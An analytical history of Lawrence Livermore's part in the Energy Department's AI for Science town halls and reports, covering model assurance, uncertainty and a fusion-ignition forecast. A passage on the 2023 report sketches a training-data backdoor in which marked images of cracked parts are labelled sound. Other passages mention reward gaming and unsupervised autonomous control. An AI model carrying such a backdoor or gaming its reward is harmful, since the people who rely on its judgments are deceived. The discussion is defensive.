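# Lawrence Livermore's part in the US Department of Energy's AI for Science town halls and reports

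## The 2019 town halls and who took part from Livermore

In 2019 and 2022, national laboratories of the US Department of Energy (DOE) gathered well over a thousand researchers to discuss what artificial intelligence (AI) could do for the department. Two reports followed: Stevens, Nichols and Yelick's *AI for Science* (the 2020 report) and *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (the 2023 report). Both include calls for research on how far scientists can trust an AI model's output. Staff of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California took part in both efforts. It is hard to tell how much they shaped the reports, because these are collective works that rarely credit a passage to a person or a laboratory. Most of the evidence comes from agendas, lists of names and staff pages.

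### Livermore and its sponsors

DOE owns 17 national laboratories and funds them through several branches. The Office of Science funds basic research and runs facilities, such as X-ray sources and supercomputers, that outside scientists can use. Berkeley Lab's *Connecting Data, Computing, and AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the office as the largest single supporter of basic research in the physical sciences in the United States. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, the effort to stop their spread.

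Livermore works mainly for NNSA. Its central job there is stockpile stewardship, which means using simulations and laboratory experiments to help keep existing warheads safe and reliable without test explosions. It also does open research, some of it funded by the Office of Science, and its computing pages in 2020 listed programs in counterterrorism, biosecurity and energy. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, about 30 miles to the west, is a separate institution that the University of California manages for the Office of Science.

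Much of Livermore's interest in AI starts from simulation. A detailed simulation can take a lot of time and computing power, so researchers train a surrogate model, a faster model fitted to the simulation's results, to use in its place. Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far off a prediction may be and what could cause the error. Verification checks that a model is implemented correctly, and validation checks that it matches reality well enough for its use. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The term came into use only after the 2019 meetings.

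An undated newsletter from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, written after November 2018, gives an example of why surrogates need checking. A team there built one to imitate simulations of shots at the National Ignition Facility, the laboratory's fusion laser. It took five input parameters and returned a set of numbers and images. The team trained versions on 100,000, one million and 10 million samples, and all of them looked sound by their overall error. But when the researchers mapped the error across the whole five-dimensional input space, they found that the version trained on 100,000 samples had several small regions of abnormally high error, which the overall figure had hidden. The mapping also exposed mistakes in the training algorithm and in the code that selected the data. Peer-Timo Bremer, one of the two contacts for that work, later registered for the town halls.

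### How the meetings worked

The town halls followed the format of meetings the laboratories had held in 2007 on exascale computing, meaning machines that perform a billion billion calculations a second. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for Science Town Halls* (2019), a September briefing for DOE's computing advisers, lists what followed the 2007 meetings: more than ten further workshops, the advisers' involvement, a national computing strategy, and finally the program that funded exascale machines and their software. AI was to be the next subject developed this way. HPCwire's *PEARC19 Keynote Charts Path to Flipped Scientific Method of In Silico Advancement* (2019) quotes Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, one of the organizers, as saying that the 2007 report never mentioned AI or machine learning.

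The organizers openly sought funding on the scale of the Exascale Computing Project. Slides by Womble (2020), who directed Oak Ridge's AI program, list laying the groundwork for a program of that size as one objective. The participants were therefore helping to build a case for funding, which is useful context for the long lists of needs in the 2020 report.

Three Office of Science laboratories ran the series. Argonne, near Chicago, held the first meeting on July 22–23, 2019. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, held the second on August 20–21, and Berkeley held the third on September 11–12. The last took place in a Washington hotel on October 22–23. The co-chairs were Stevens from Argonne, Jeffrey Nichols from Oak Ridge and Katherine Yelick from Berkeley. The Office of Science's computing research office sponsored the Washington meeting, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence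 for Science Town Hall Meeting* (2019).

At the first three meetings, participants spent the first day, after the plenary talks, in breakout sessions on applications such as materials, climate, biology and energy. The organizers asked each group to name a challenge problem and say why it mattered, what kind of AI and how much data and computing it would need, and whether it was a goal for three, five or ten years. On the second day, the groups re-formed around technology that many fields share, namely mathematics, software, data, hardware and computing facilities. They had to say which applications needed the work and why DOE in particular should do it. According to the invitation, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for Science Town Hall*, every session would have two scientific co-leads, a scribe and a technical writer. Each group then had five or ten minutes to report back to everyone.

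Participants in an Oak Ridge session on the numerical side of machine learning, for example, wanted models that stay accurate when the data shift a little. They proposed shared test problems within three to five years and a rigorous theory for choosing a model's design within 10 to 15 years.

After the third meeting, teams covering seven application areas and seven shared technologies each summarized the results in six pages and a dozen slides. Participants reviewed and amended these drafts at the Washington meeting, and the final versions were used in the report. Nearly all of the report's 16 chapters follow the same structure, covering the state of the art, the grand challenges, the advances expected in the next decade, ways to speed them up, and the outcomes. insideHPC's *Argonne Publishes AI for Science Report* (2020) dates the report's release to February 2020. The tenth chapter, "AI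 Foundations and Open Problems", contains the passages on assurance, which means establishing whether an AI model was built, trained and deployed so that it suits its intended use.

The 2020 report puts attendance at more than 1,000 scientists and engineers, while the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (2020), the outside panel that advises DOE on computing research, put it at over 1,300. The larger figure is probably the sum of registrations for the four meetings. Slides from April 2020 by Stevens, Taylor and colleagues, also titled *AI for Science*, list 357 for Argonne, 330 for Oak Ridge, 349 for Berkeley and 273 for Washington, a total of 1,309. Anyone who registered for two meetings would be counted twice, and the organizers had planned for some overlap, so "more than 1,000" is the safer figure.

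### Livermore's people

The 2020 report ends with a combined list of registrants. It has 21 entries for Livermore, but "Katherine Lewis" and "Katie Lewis" are almost certainly the same person, which leaves 20 people, or about one in fifty of those attending. The list does not show which meeting each person signed up for or whether they came. The agendas list the leaders of each session, including five people from Livermore who each led one session.

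Barry Chen and Christine Sweeney of Los Alamos National Laboratory co-led one of two parallel sessions on imaging and scientific user facilities at Argonne. Chen had joined Livermore in 2005 with a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science. His first project was software that used images to find defects in the National Ignition Facility's laser optics, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Applies machine learning and artificial intelligence to security applications*. He later worked on neural networks that place related images, text and video close together in one mathematical space, so that an analyst looking for signs of weapons work could search for "centrifuge" and find all three. He led Livermore's Knowledge Systems and Informatics Group around 2016, according to SC16's conference biography *Barry Chen*.

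On the second day at Argonne, Ana Kupresanin co-led a session on optimization, uncertainty quantification and statistics with Earl Lawrence of Los Alamos. She had joined Livermore as a statistician in 2009, straight from her doctorate. Her work there included climate modeling, nuclear forensics and stockpile stewardship (Berkeley Lab, 2023). By March 2021 she was deputy director of the Center for Applied Scientific Computing, Livermore's research group for computational mathematics, computer science and data science (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *Ana Kupresanin featured in FOE alumni spotlight*).

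The center's director, Jeffrey Hittinger, co-led a session at Oak Ridge on science-informed learning, which means building known physics or chemistry into a model so that it doesn't have to learn everything from data. He specialized in simulating plasmas and had been at the laboratory since 2000, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Jeffrey A. F. Hittinger*. He also connected Livermore to another part of DOE, the Office of Science. A Krell Institute profile says he managed the research at Livermore that the Office of Science's computing office paid for.

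Hittinger had already raised concerns about machine learning in the newsletter that described the fusion surrogate. He wrote that training a neural network on the same data in a different order can produce a completely different model, and that a slight change to the input can produce a completely wrong answer. He also asked what could be said about a model's likely error on data unlike its training data. To address these problems, he wrote, "we must place ML and AI on a firm theoretical foundation," much as numerical analysis had done for simulation. These concerns are close to those that Stevens and colleagues later grouped under assurance. But Hittinger was drawing on an earlier DOE report on scientific machine learning, and the concerns were widely shared among DOE's applied mathematicians, so the resemblance is poor evidence that the ideas passed from Livermore into the 2020 report.

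James Belak co-led the Oak Ridge session on advanced manufacturing with Oak Ridge's Stuart Slattery and Vincent Paquit. Katherine Lewis and Berkeley's Marcus Day led the Berkeley session on using AI with simulation. The other 15 Livermore registrants were Bremer, Vic Castillo, Lori Diachin, Rishi Ganeriwala, Amy Gryshuk, T. Yong Han, Bruce Hendrickson, Ian Karlin, Mark Miller, Terrell Mundhenk, Brenda Ng, Brian Spears, Shivshankar Sundaram, Brian Van Essen and Xueqiao Xu.

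No one from Livermore led a session in Washington, but this is weak evidence about Livermore's involvement because every co-lead there came from Argonne, Oak Ridge or Berkeley.

### Why the share was small

Los Alamos and Sandia, the other two NNSA weapons laboratories, are a fairer comparison for Livermore than the host laboratories. The figures below are counts of names in the front matter, agendas and appendices of the 2020 report, excluding people with joint appointments.

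| | Livermore | Los Alamos | Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrants | 20 | 50 | 61 |
| Breakout sessions co-led (of 82) | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Chapter leads (of 52) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing team (of 85) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The weapons laboratories sent some 130 people and had two of the 85 members of the writing team. The three laboratories that hosted the meetings also supplied most of the writing team, with 79 members and 50 of the 52 chapter leads. The report's chapters cover fields such as high-energy physics, biology and energy infrastructure, and none is about nuclear weapons. Oak Ridge's briefing mentions separate studies of research needs that would follow for the Office of Science, the applied energy offices and NNSA, so the organizers seem to have expected the weapons side to identify its own needs later.

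Livermore sent fewer than half as many people as Los Alamos, and none of this explains why. Distance is very unlikely to be the reason, since one of the four meetings was 30 miles away. Livermore's attendees were about as likely to lead a session as those from the other two laboratories. By July 2022 the laboratory had a more central role, and Partnership on AI (2022) lists it as co-organizer, with Berkeley, of one of that summer's workshops.

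Kupresanin is the only person from Livermore among both the chapter leads and the writing team. She was also the only chapter lead from a national laboratory other than the three hosts. The report groups the leads by employer and does not match them to chapters, so it is uncertain which one she led. Her specialty and her session at Argonne suggest the chapter on AI foundations, which contains the assurance material. But that subject already had three leaders in Washington, one from each host laboratory (David Womble, Stefan Wild and Prabhat, who goes by one name), and all three are also chapter leads.

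Kupresanin seems at least as likely to have led the fusion chapter. Berkeley Lab notes that Kupresanin co-chaired a DOE workshop on machine learning for fusion. The only other chapter lead from outside the host laboratories, David Humphreys, worked for General Atomics, which runs a large fusion experiment for DOE. Fusion is also the only chapter subject without its own session on the Washington agenda, so there was no existing trio from the host laboratories to lead the chapter. This is an inference from lists of names and could be wrong, but it is enough reason not to attribute the report's requests on assurance to Kupresanin or Livermore merely because a Livermore statistician was among the chapter leads.

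## What the 2020 report asked for on assurance

Chapter 10 of the 2020 report says that applying machine learning "remains predominantly an art" because people had adopted the techniques much faster than anyone could explain them. It names three grand challenges: building scientific knowledge into models, establishing assurance, and reducing the data and computing needed for training.

### The definition and its parts

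Stevens and colleagues define assurance in terms of whether a model suits its "intended use" or, more briefly, whether and when people can trust it. By this definition, people can assure a model only for a particular job. A surrogate that is good enough for picking promising laser settings may be too crude for certifying a weapon part.

The chapter then lists what assurance includes, with few tests. For most of the items, though, statisticians and computer scientists already had one.

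Researchers check a model's validity by comparing its answers with measurements that they kept out of training, taken under the conditions in which they plan to use the model. A low average error is not enough, because it can hide pockets of high error, as it did in Livermore's fusion surrogate. The report describes validation as determining whether a model is appropriate for the application or decision at hand. That is nearly its definition of assurance, so it is hard to distinguish validation from the assurance it is part of.

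Robustness is the ability to cope with errors in the input or while the program is running, and with rare events missing from the training data. A tester adds small errors to the input and checks how much the output changes. The most worrying failure in the 2020 report is a classifier changing its answer after a change too small for the eye to see. Testing resistance to adversarial attack is harsher than testing with random noise, because an attacker searches for the input that does the most damage. A model that easily handles ordinary noise can still fail under attack.

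The 2020 report mentions reproducibility once. The obvious test is to train the model again on the same data, with a different random start or the data in a different order, and compare the two versions' answers. If they score equally well overall but give different answers for a particular case, a scientist has no good reason to trust either answer. Hittinger had made much the same complaint in Livermore's newsletter.

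Uncertainty quantification is reliable when a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives a 90% confidence range for each prediction, about nine in ten of the true values should fall inside their ranges. Overconfident models give ranges that are too narrow. According to the 2020 report, established methods should work where AI is applied to physics, but the outlook for classification is less hopeful. Bayesian neural networks, which keep a spread of plausible values for each internal setting instead of a single value, take too much computing for many problems.

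Explainability means being able to say why a model gave its answer. The report calls for matching what a network has represented internally to concepts that a physicist or chemist would recognize. An explanation can be persuasive but wrong if it describes sensible reasoning that the network did not follow. The report does not say how to detect this, which seems a real gap, since it also calls for explanations to serve as a basis for trust.

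The training data need a separate check because they may contain too little information for the task, or a coincidental pattern that the model learns as a rule. If all the flawed samples in a set of images came from one microscope, a network could learn to recognize the microscope rather than the flaws. Testing the network on images from another microscope would reveal the problem.

In the last and most theoretical part, the writers want provable methods for deciding whether a problem is computable (some procedure can calculate the answer), learnable (a finite amount of data can lead to a good approximation) and expressible (the chosen type of model can represent the answer). They cite *Learnability Can Be Undecidable*, a 2019 paper by Ben-David and colleagues, which describes a problem whose learnability can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics. In practice,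 a more likely failure is that a team spends years collecting data that could never have determined the quantity it wanted.

### The research it proposed

The chapter lists 12 areas for work over the following decade, about five of which directly concern assurance. The writers ask whether researchers can "meaningfully" bound a model's prediction errors. An error bound is a guarantee that the model's answer lies within a certain distance of the true one for every input in a stated range.

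The chapter gives no formula, but a simple case shows why an error bound can be easy to prove yet too loose to use. Suppose a surrogate matches the simulation exactly at every training point, no input in the range is further than *h* from a training point, and neither the simulation's output nor the surrogate's changes by more than *L* per unit of input. The error can then never exceed 2*Lh*. To halve that bound by adding data, researchers must halve *h*, which takes about 2⁵, or 32, times as many simulations with five inputs, and 256 times as many with eight. Livermore's fusion team went from 100,000 samples to 10 million, but with five inputs that hundredfold increase shrinks the spacing by a factor of only about 2.5. This is one reason the chapter emphasizes scientific knowledge, since requiring a model to conserve energy, for example, rules out some of the errors it could otherwise make.

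*AI for Science* also asks for the limits of generalization, meaning how far from its training data a model can be used before its errors become unacceptable. For surrogates, it asks for proofs about interpolation (prediction between known points) and extrapolation (prediction beyond them). The formula above covers only interpolation. Models that keep learning after deployment are harder to assure because they change after they have been validated. The report says that such systems must "remain validated" and leaves the method to future research.

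The 2020 report's most ambitious proposal on assurance is for AI models to investigate cause and effect themselves, by forming a hypothesis about what would happen if one thing were different and then designing an experiment to test it. The report describes whether a model makes the right decision for the right reason as a fundamental question that a single training dataset usually cannot answer. Suppose a model predicts defects in printed metal parts from the humidity of the workshop. Humidity may cause the defects, or temperature may cause them and humidity may just rise and fall with it. If the two always changed together in past records, those records can't show which one is responsible. To find out, somebody has to hold the temperature steady, change the humidity and count the defects.

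The chapter ends with the argument that "business-as-usual" funding would be insufficient. One of its four suggested investments covers robustness, uncertainty quantification and interpretability together, on the grounds that this would speed up scientists' adoption of AI. It is hard to say when anyone has met these requests, because the chapter gives no budget, no deadline more precise than the decade, and none of the shared test problems that participants in an Oak Ridge session had wanted within three to five years.

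### Who wrote it

Chapter 10 is unsigned, and none of the three people who led the Washington session on its subject worked for Livermore. One of them, Stefan Wild of Argonne, appears in the agendas more consistently than anyone else. He co-led a session on related mathematics at all four meetings.

Wild co-led a session at Argonne that ran in parallel with Kupresanin's and covered the same topics. Staff from Sandia and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory led the session on uncertainty quantification at Berkeley. Hittinger's session on science-informed learning was closer to the chapter's first grand challenge than to assurance. Staff from Livermore and several other laboratories therefore helped lead discussions of subjects the chapter covers, but nothing in the agendas or lists of names links the wording on assurance to any of them. The chapter also cites a 2019 DOE workshop report on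 scientific machine learning, probably the one Hittinger had drawn on, so a shared source may explain why his concerns resemble the chapter's.

### An example: forecasting fusion ignition

A forecast that Livermore made in late 2022 is a practical example of several of these questions. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*, Brian Spears, who led the work, and his colleague Jim Brase had been developing the approach for about six years, and the laboratory paid for the wider effort from its internal research fund. Spears, Bremer and Van Essen had all registered for the town halls, but the project began before those meetings and did not come out of the 2020 report.

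The National Ignition Facility fires 192 laser beams into a cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which crush a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse. The laboratory defined ignition as getting more energy out of the fusion than the laser delivered. In August 2021 a shot with 1.9 megajoules of laser energy produced 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy. When the team repeated the shot, it found that the design was extremely sensitive to small differences in the capsules and in how the laser delivered its energy. For the next campaign the designers had 2.05 megajoules and a capsule with a thicker shell, and they wanted to know the chance that it would ignite.

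Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023) describe the method in workshop slides titled *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*. They began with about 30,000 simulations of the capsule, varying eight inputs, including the timing of the shock waves, the length of the X-ray pulse, the amount of capsule material that mixes into the fuel, and several kinds of lopsidedness. They then trained a neural network to imitate the simulations.

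The team then worked backwards from each real shot, looking for combinations of the eight inputs that would reproduce what the instruments had measured, such as the number of neutrons and the temperature of the fuel. This takes about a million trial runs, far too many for the simulation itself, so they needed the surrogate. Combining the results gave them a statistical picture of how shots vary. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* quotes Kelli Humbird, a member of the team, calling it "a distribution of things that go wrong".

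The team had perhaps two weeks to apply this to the new design, too little time for another 30,000 simulations. They ran a few dozen at carefully chosen points and used them to adjust the existing network, a technique called transfer learning. Then they fed the distribution of things that go wrong through the adjusted network and calculated the share of outcomes above 2.05 megajoules. If 5,020 of 10,000 simulated outcomes exceed that threshold, the forecast is 50.2%.

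That was the figure for the December design, compared with 17.3% for the August 2021 design, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The team showed its results to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot, which produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy on December 5, 2022. FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment* reported that the model had found a net energy gain "likely", which overstates odds that were about even.

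Other accounts give different numbers. Kustowski and colleagues put the chances at 48% for the December shot and 7% for the earlier one. Gizmodo reports that the team's 2025 paper in *Science* gave the December shot 74%. Humbird told the outlet that later changes to the model's physics had raised a figure from 50 to 70%. Gizmodo calls that figure the model's accuracy, but it looks much more like the probability of ignition. If so, the 74% comes from a model the team revised after learning the result, and the forecast near 50% is the one to judge.

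One success is very little evidence of whether such a forecast was accurate. The shot could have succeeded even if its true chance was only 20%, while a true chance of 90% would have made the forecast much too cautious. Statisticians often score a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether the shot succeeds or fails.

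A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 50% chance happen about half the time, and checking that takes many forecasts. If the team gave 20 independent shots a 50% chance each and was right, between 6 and 14 would succeed about 96% of the time. But if the true chance were 70%, there would still be 14 or fewer successes 58% of the time, so the error would go unnoticed more often than not. Humbird put the facility's ignition attempts at a couple of dozen a year, and each new design changes the odds. Errors are easier to detect in forecasts close to 0% or 100%. Kustowski and colleagues gave one untested design a 93% chance of ignition, and if that were right, two shots in a row would both fail only about once in 200 tries.

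"One good prediction doesn't validate a model," Humbird said after the shot. By November 2023, Kustowski and colleagues were saying that later shots at the higher energy had validated the predictions. They plotted the results against the region where the model expected half of all outcomes to fall, but didn't report how many landed inside it. If the model's uncertainty estimates were right, about half should have. If nearly all did, the model would be overstating its uncertainty.

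The forecast does best on Chapter 10's call for uncertainty quantification, since it gives a distribution of possible yields based on how real shots had varied. It also does fairly well on explanation, because its inputs are physical quantities and a designer can see which flaw is causing the largest energy loss.

It is much weaker on generalization. The team assumed that the new design would go wrong in the same ways as the old one, and no data on the old design could confirm that. The training data were also thin. The slides' diagram of how the team estimated variation shows four shots, and eight inputs have 28 pairs that might be correlated, so the estimate must have relied heavily on simulations and the team's assumptions. More than one combination of flaws may also fit the same measurements, so the model could forecast the yield correctly while identifying the wrong flaw, which is the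 chapter's question about being right for the right reason. On reproducibility, the same group's figures for the same shot range from 48% to 74%, which roughly indicates how much they depend on modeling choices. None of these headline figures came with a margin of error.

### What the chapter leaves out

The definition of assurance suits the fusion model well because the model has a single intended use, but it suits general-purpose systems badly. A chatbot or an agent that can write code, plan experiments and answer questions about chemistry has no single intended use to check it against. The report mentions artificial general intelligence once, as a possible ultimate goal of AI research, then turns immediately to tools that help people do science.

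The 2020 report discusses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The problems it lists are expensive training, a narrow range of application and a lack of robustness. It doesn't consider that a system might earn its reward in a way its designers never intended. The only adversaries it considers are people attacking the model, not people using a working model to do harm.

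This scope was reasonable for the surrogates and image classifiers that DOE's laboratories were mostly building in 2019, but it is harder to defend given the rest of the report. The last chapter anticipates that within ten years AI will direct data and computing resources across a network of DOE facilities "without a human in the loop". Chapter 10 names the control of large scientific facilities as a use for which assurance is vital, but proposes no research on how staff would supervise or stop such a system.

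## The 2022 workshops and the 2023 report

The 2019 town halls were mainly an Office of Science exercise, but NNSA helped guide the work when the laboratories gathered researchers again in the summer of 2022. The resulting U.S. Department of Energy report, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, came out in May 2023. Unlike the 2020 report, it had "energy" and "security" in its title and included a chapter on nuclear weapons and non-proliferation. The department lists both the Office of Science and NNSA as sponsors in its official record of the report.

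### Three workshops

Argonne, Berkeley and Oak Ridge, which had run the 2019 meetings, now shared the work with the three weapons laboratories. Each of the six had one seat on the program committee. They seem to have worked in pairs, judging by who opened each workshop. Oak Ridge and Los Alamos staff opened the first, on June 14–16 at Tennessee State University. Berkeley and Livermore staff opened the second, on July 26–28 at the University of California, Davis. Argonne and Sandia staff led the third, on August 16–18 at Bowie State University in Maryland.

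The workshops followed a format close to that of the 2019 town halls. After the opening talks, participants split into ten sessions on applications. The next day they split into ten more on shared technology, such as mathematics, software and data. On the third day they reported back, and the writing team stayed on to draft. The main difference was that the organizers built each workshop around two AI techniques instead of fields of science.

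The Davis workshop covered foundation models and inverse design, which starts from the desired properties and searches for a material or part that has them. One session was called "Emerging Threats in the AI Era", and Tina Park of Partnership on AI gave a talk on bias. The workshop took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to a footnote in the 2023 report, ChatGPT reached 100 million users while the report was being compiled. The passages on public concern about chatbots therefore reflect later events rather than what participants said at the workshops.

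### Livermore's part

Rob Neely, a program director at Livermore, sat on the program committee and welcomed participants to Davis. Brian Spears, who was then leading the fusion forecasting work, opened that workshop with Berkeley's Bert de Jong, and the two gave the groups their instructions.

The table gives counts of names in the front matter, agendas and registration lists, leaving out duplicate entries.

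| | Livermore | Los Alamos | Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrants, 2019 | 20 | 50 | 61 |
| Registrants, 2022 | 33 | 35 | 33 |
| Session chairs and co-chairs, third workshop (of 40) | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Key contributors to the 2023 report (of 39) | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Livermore sent more people than in 2019 even though total registration fell from more than 1,000 to about 410, so its share rose from roughly one in fifty to one in twelve. Its seven key contributors were Timo Bremer, Michael Goldman, Ana Kupresanin, Luc Peterson, Spears, Dave Stevens and Brian Van Essen. Argonne, Berkeley and Oak Ridge, which had supplied nearly the whole writing team in 2020, also had seven each.

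Only the third workshop's agenda lists session leaders. Peterson, Stevens and Van Essen chaired sessions on data from large instruments, automated manufacturing and software for automated discovery. Bremer co-chaired one on workflows (the chains of programs that link instruments, simulations and AI models), and Chunhua Liao co-chaired one on AI-assisted programming. Nobody from Livermore led either mathematics session, the two closest to the report's main chapter on trust. Livermore staff may well have led sessions at Davis, but the agenda does not show it.

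Like the 2020 report, the 2023 report lists contributors without matching them to chapters. Kupresanin is on the list again, and so are Earl Lawrence and Stefan Wild, who both led sessions on uncertainty or related mathematics in 2019. Some of the same specialists therefore contributed to both exercises, which may explain part of the overlap between the reports.

Van Essen had also written the U.S. Department of Energy's *AI@DOE Interim Executive Report* (2022) with Ray Grout, Kelly Rose and Valerie Taylor of three other laboratories. The *Interim Executive Report* summarizes roundtables held between December 2021 and February 2022 and sets out four challenges for the coming decade: scientific discovery, faster responses to national and global problems, care of the environment and critical infrastructure, and using AI to "support high consequence decisions while managing risk". The last of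 these is the closest to trust. The 2023 report lists the interim report among its references and takes its main recommendation on ethics from the roundtables.

### How the report is organized

The report has 19 chapters in four parts. The first part covers six AI approaches: surrogate models, foundation models, inverse design, control of complex systems such as power grids, robotic laboratories, and AI for programming. The second applies them to the work of the Office of Science, the energy offices and NNSA. The third covers shared technology, and the last covers workforce, ethics, computing and data. Requests about trust appear throughout, but most of the detail is in Chapter 10, on NNSA, and Chapter 12, on mathematics.

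### Testing models that have many uses

The introduction describes a shift from building a separate model for each task to adapting one model to many tasks. It concludes that DOE will need "extensive and rigorous evaluation suites", sets of tests that go much further than those DOE's simulation projects were using.

To be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than 1% of cases, a tester has to run about 300 randomly chosen cases without seeing a failure. A surrogate with one task needs one such set. A foundation model with 50 tasks needs 50 sets, or about 15,000 cases, because doing well at summarizing inspection reports is little evidence that a model can predict metal fatigue. The tester has to test the model again after any substantial update. Chapter 12 acknowledges that verifying and validating models could become unsustainable as they grow.

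Chapter 12 also calls for these checks at every stage of building a model. If a model performs badly, staff should be able to tell whether the cause is the data, the training algorithm or the wrong type of model. They should check that the software behaves properly on new hardware, and work out the model's "operational envelope", the range of conditions in which people can rely on it. Combining models makes errors more likely. If ten models in a chain are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten will be right only about 90% of the time. The chapter therefore calls for ways to certify combinations as well as single models.

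Another worry is corrupted training data, whether accidental or deliberate. An attacker might add pictures of cracked parts labeled as sound, each with the same small mark in one corner. A model trained on them could still catch cracks in unmarked pictures and pass ordinary tests, but approve any cracked part whose picture carried the mark. Chapter 12 calls for ways to measure how sensitive a model is to such attacks. Chapter 10, by NNSA writers, calls for detailed records of the data and algorithms behind each model. Good records would help staff trace bad data after somebody had found it, but they wouldn't reveal the problem.

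Chapter 12 sets a practical standard for explanation by requiring an AI system to provide "suitable evidence, as judged by the decision-maker". It proposes cognitive science studies of how people come to trust a system, and methods for identifying which data a model used to reach an answer. The standard recognizes that an engineer and a senior official may need different explanations, but a decision-maker can find poor evidence convincing. The chapter itself warns that a certificate without sound mathematics behind it would be worse than none, because it would create false confidence.

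That warning is in tension with another of the chapter's requests, for AI systems that tune themselves and provide "self-certified notions of trust". The reason given is that the systems will become too large and complex for human experts to check unaided. That may be true, but somebody would still have to validate the part of the system that does the certifying, and the chapter gives no method for doing so.

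### What nuclear weapons work would require

Chapter 10 has the report's most concrete rule for when to rely on a model. Weapons simulations combine many modules, each handling a different kind of physics. The chapter proposes replacing the slowest modules with surrogate models that could run thousands of times faster. Each time the simulation called a surrogate, a separate check would estimate the uncertainty of its answer. If the uncertainty was within an acceptable limit, the simulation would use the answer. Otherwise it would run the original module and add the case to the surrogate's training data.

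This design is sensible, but rejecting the surrogate's answers slows the simulation. Suppose a surrogate is 1,000 times faster than the module it replaces. If the check accepts 90% of its answers, that part of the simulation runs only about ten times faster, because the slow module still handles the remaining 10%. At 99% acceptance, it runs about 90 times faster. Staff would therefore have a strong incentive to loosen the limit, and the chapter does not specify what the limit should be or who should set it.

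The rule also depends entirely on the uncertainty estimate. If a surrogate gives a wrong answer with low uncertainty on an unfamiliar case, the check will accept it. According to Chapter 12, uncertainty methods developed for one type of model may not work on another, and methods for the type behind large language models were still at an early stage. Chapter 10 also requires that researchers be able to interpret each model and how the models interact, which might help them catch some of these errors.

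For manufacturing, the goal is parts that are "born qualified". Sensors would watch a part as a machine made it, and a model would certify it without further inspection. The writers hope that such digital methods could cut production times by half or more. But the model would replace the inspection that might expose its mistakes. A laboratory could reduce this risk by continuing to inspect a random sample of parts, though the chapter doesn't propose it.

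Checking weapons already in service is harder still. The laboratories assess the stockpile every year and report to the president. The NNSA chapter calls for a digital twin, a computer model kept up to date with measurements, for every deployed system. But there are few weapons of each type and very few examples of failure, so for a rare defect nobody could assemble anything like the 300 test cases in the calculation above. The chapter proposes simulating aging parts and training a model on the results, but acknowledges that the necessary models of aging materials "do not yet exist". Even if they did, a classifier trained this way would mostly learn to recognize the kinds of damage that the simulation's designers had thought of.

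Non-proliferation analysts face a similar shortage of real cases. Suppose one shipment in 100,000 is illicit, and a model flags 99% of illicit shipments and 1% of innocent ones. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every illicit shipment it caught. The report says people must be able to audit how developers built and trained such a model, as well as what it predicts, before anyone acts on it.

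### Ethics

Chapter 16 is mostly about recruiting and training staff. Its main recommendation on ethics is an advisory framework to "help guide and address AI R&D ethical questions", an idea from the roundtables. The chapter criticizes public statements on AI for offering broad principles without tools for applying them, and says DOE's framework should include practical guidance. It supplies none, so it has much the same weakness.

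The chapter also predicts that AI will take over many entry-level tasks and leave scientists more time for creative work. But junior staff learn what a plausible result looks like partly by doing routine work. If that work disappears, the laboratories will need another way to train the experts who are supposed to check whether the models can be trusted.

### Comparison with the 2020 report

The table compares Chapter 10 of the 2020 report with the chapters of the 2023 report on NNSA and mathematics, together with the introduction.

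| Subject | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for trust | Suitability for an intended use | Evidence that satisfies the decision-maker |
| Errors | Bounds on prediction errors | Performance bounds and the conditions in which a model is reliable |
| Uncertainty | Bayesian networks too costly for many problems | Cost still a problem; new methods needed for language-model designs |
| Training data | Too little information, or misleading patterns | Also deliberate corruption |
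| Limits of learning | Whether a problem is computable, learnable and expressible | Whether a dataset is good enough for the task |
| Cause and effect | AI that designs experiments to test causes | Tracing weapon defects to their causes |
| Timetable | The next decade | Goals for 1–3, 3–5 and 5–10 or more years |

Chapter 12 keeps most of the earlier technical program but no longer organizes it around the word "assurance". It also drops the most abstract question, whether some problems are impossible to learn even in principle, which is a small loss in practice. The narrower treatment of cause and effect is more serious. Whether a model is right for the right reason matters just as much for a foundation model, but the chapter contains no general research program on this question.

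The timetable is an improvement. The report set a three-year goal of developing methods for judging how much data a task needs and doing basic studies of what makes people trust a system. The goals for years three to five were verification and validation for the whole model-building process, and theory that predicts how a model will perform outside its training data. Self-guided systems for discovery and control came last. Counting from the report's publication, the first goals were due by May 2026 and the second are due by May 2028. But the report set no measurable targets for these goals, so it would be easy to declare almost any of them met.

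Large language models account for much of what is new in the 2023 report: the evaluation suites for models with many uses, the concern about unplanned capabilities, and the urgency of the ethics chapter. The executive summary quotes a warning from an association of AI researchers that AI could "empower bad actors with new tools". The 2020 report's chapter on AI foundations considered only attacks on a model. The 2023 report recognizes that people may also use a working model to do harm, but neither Chapter 10 nor Chapter 12 includes research on preventing it.

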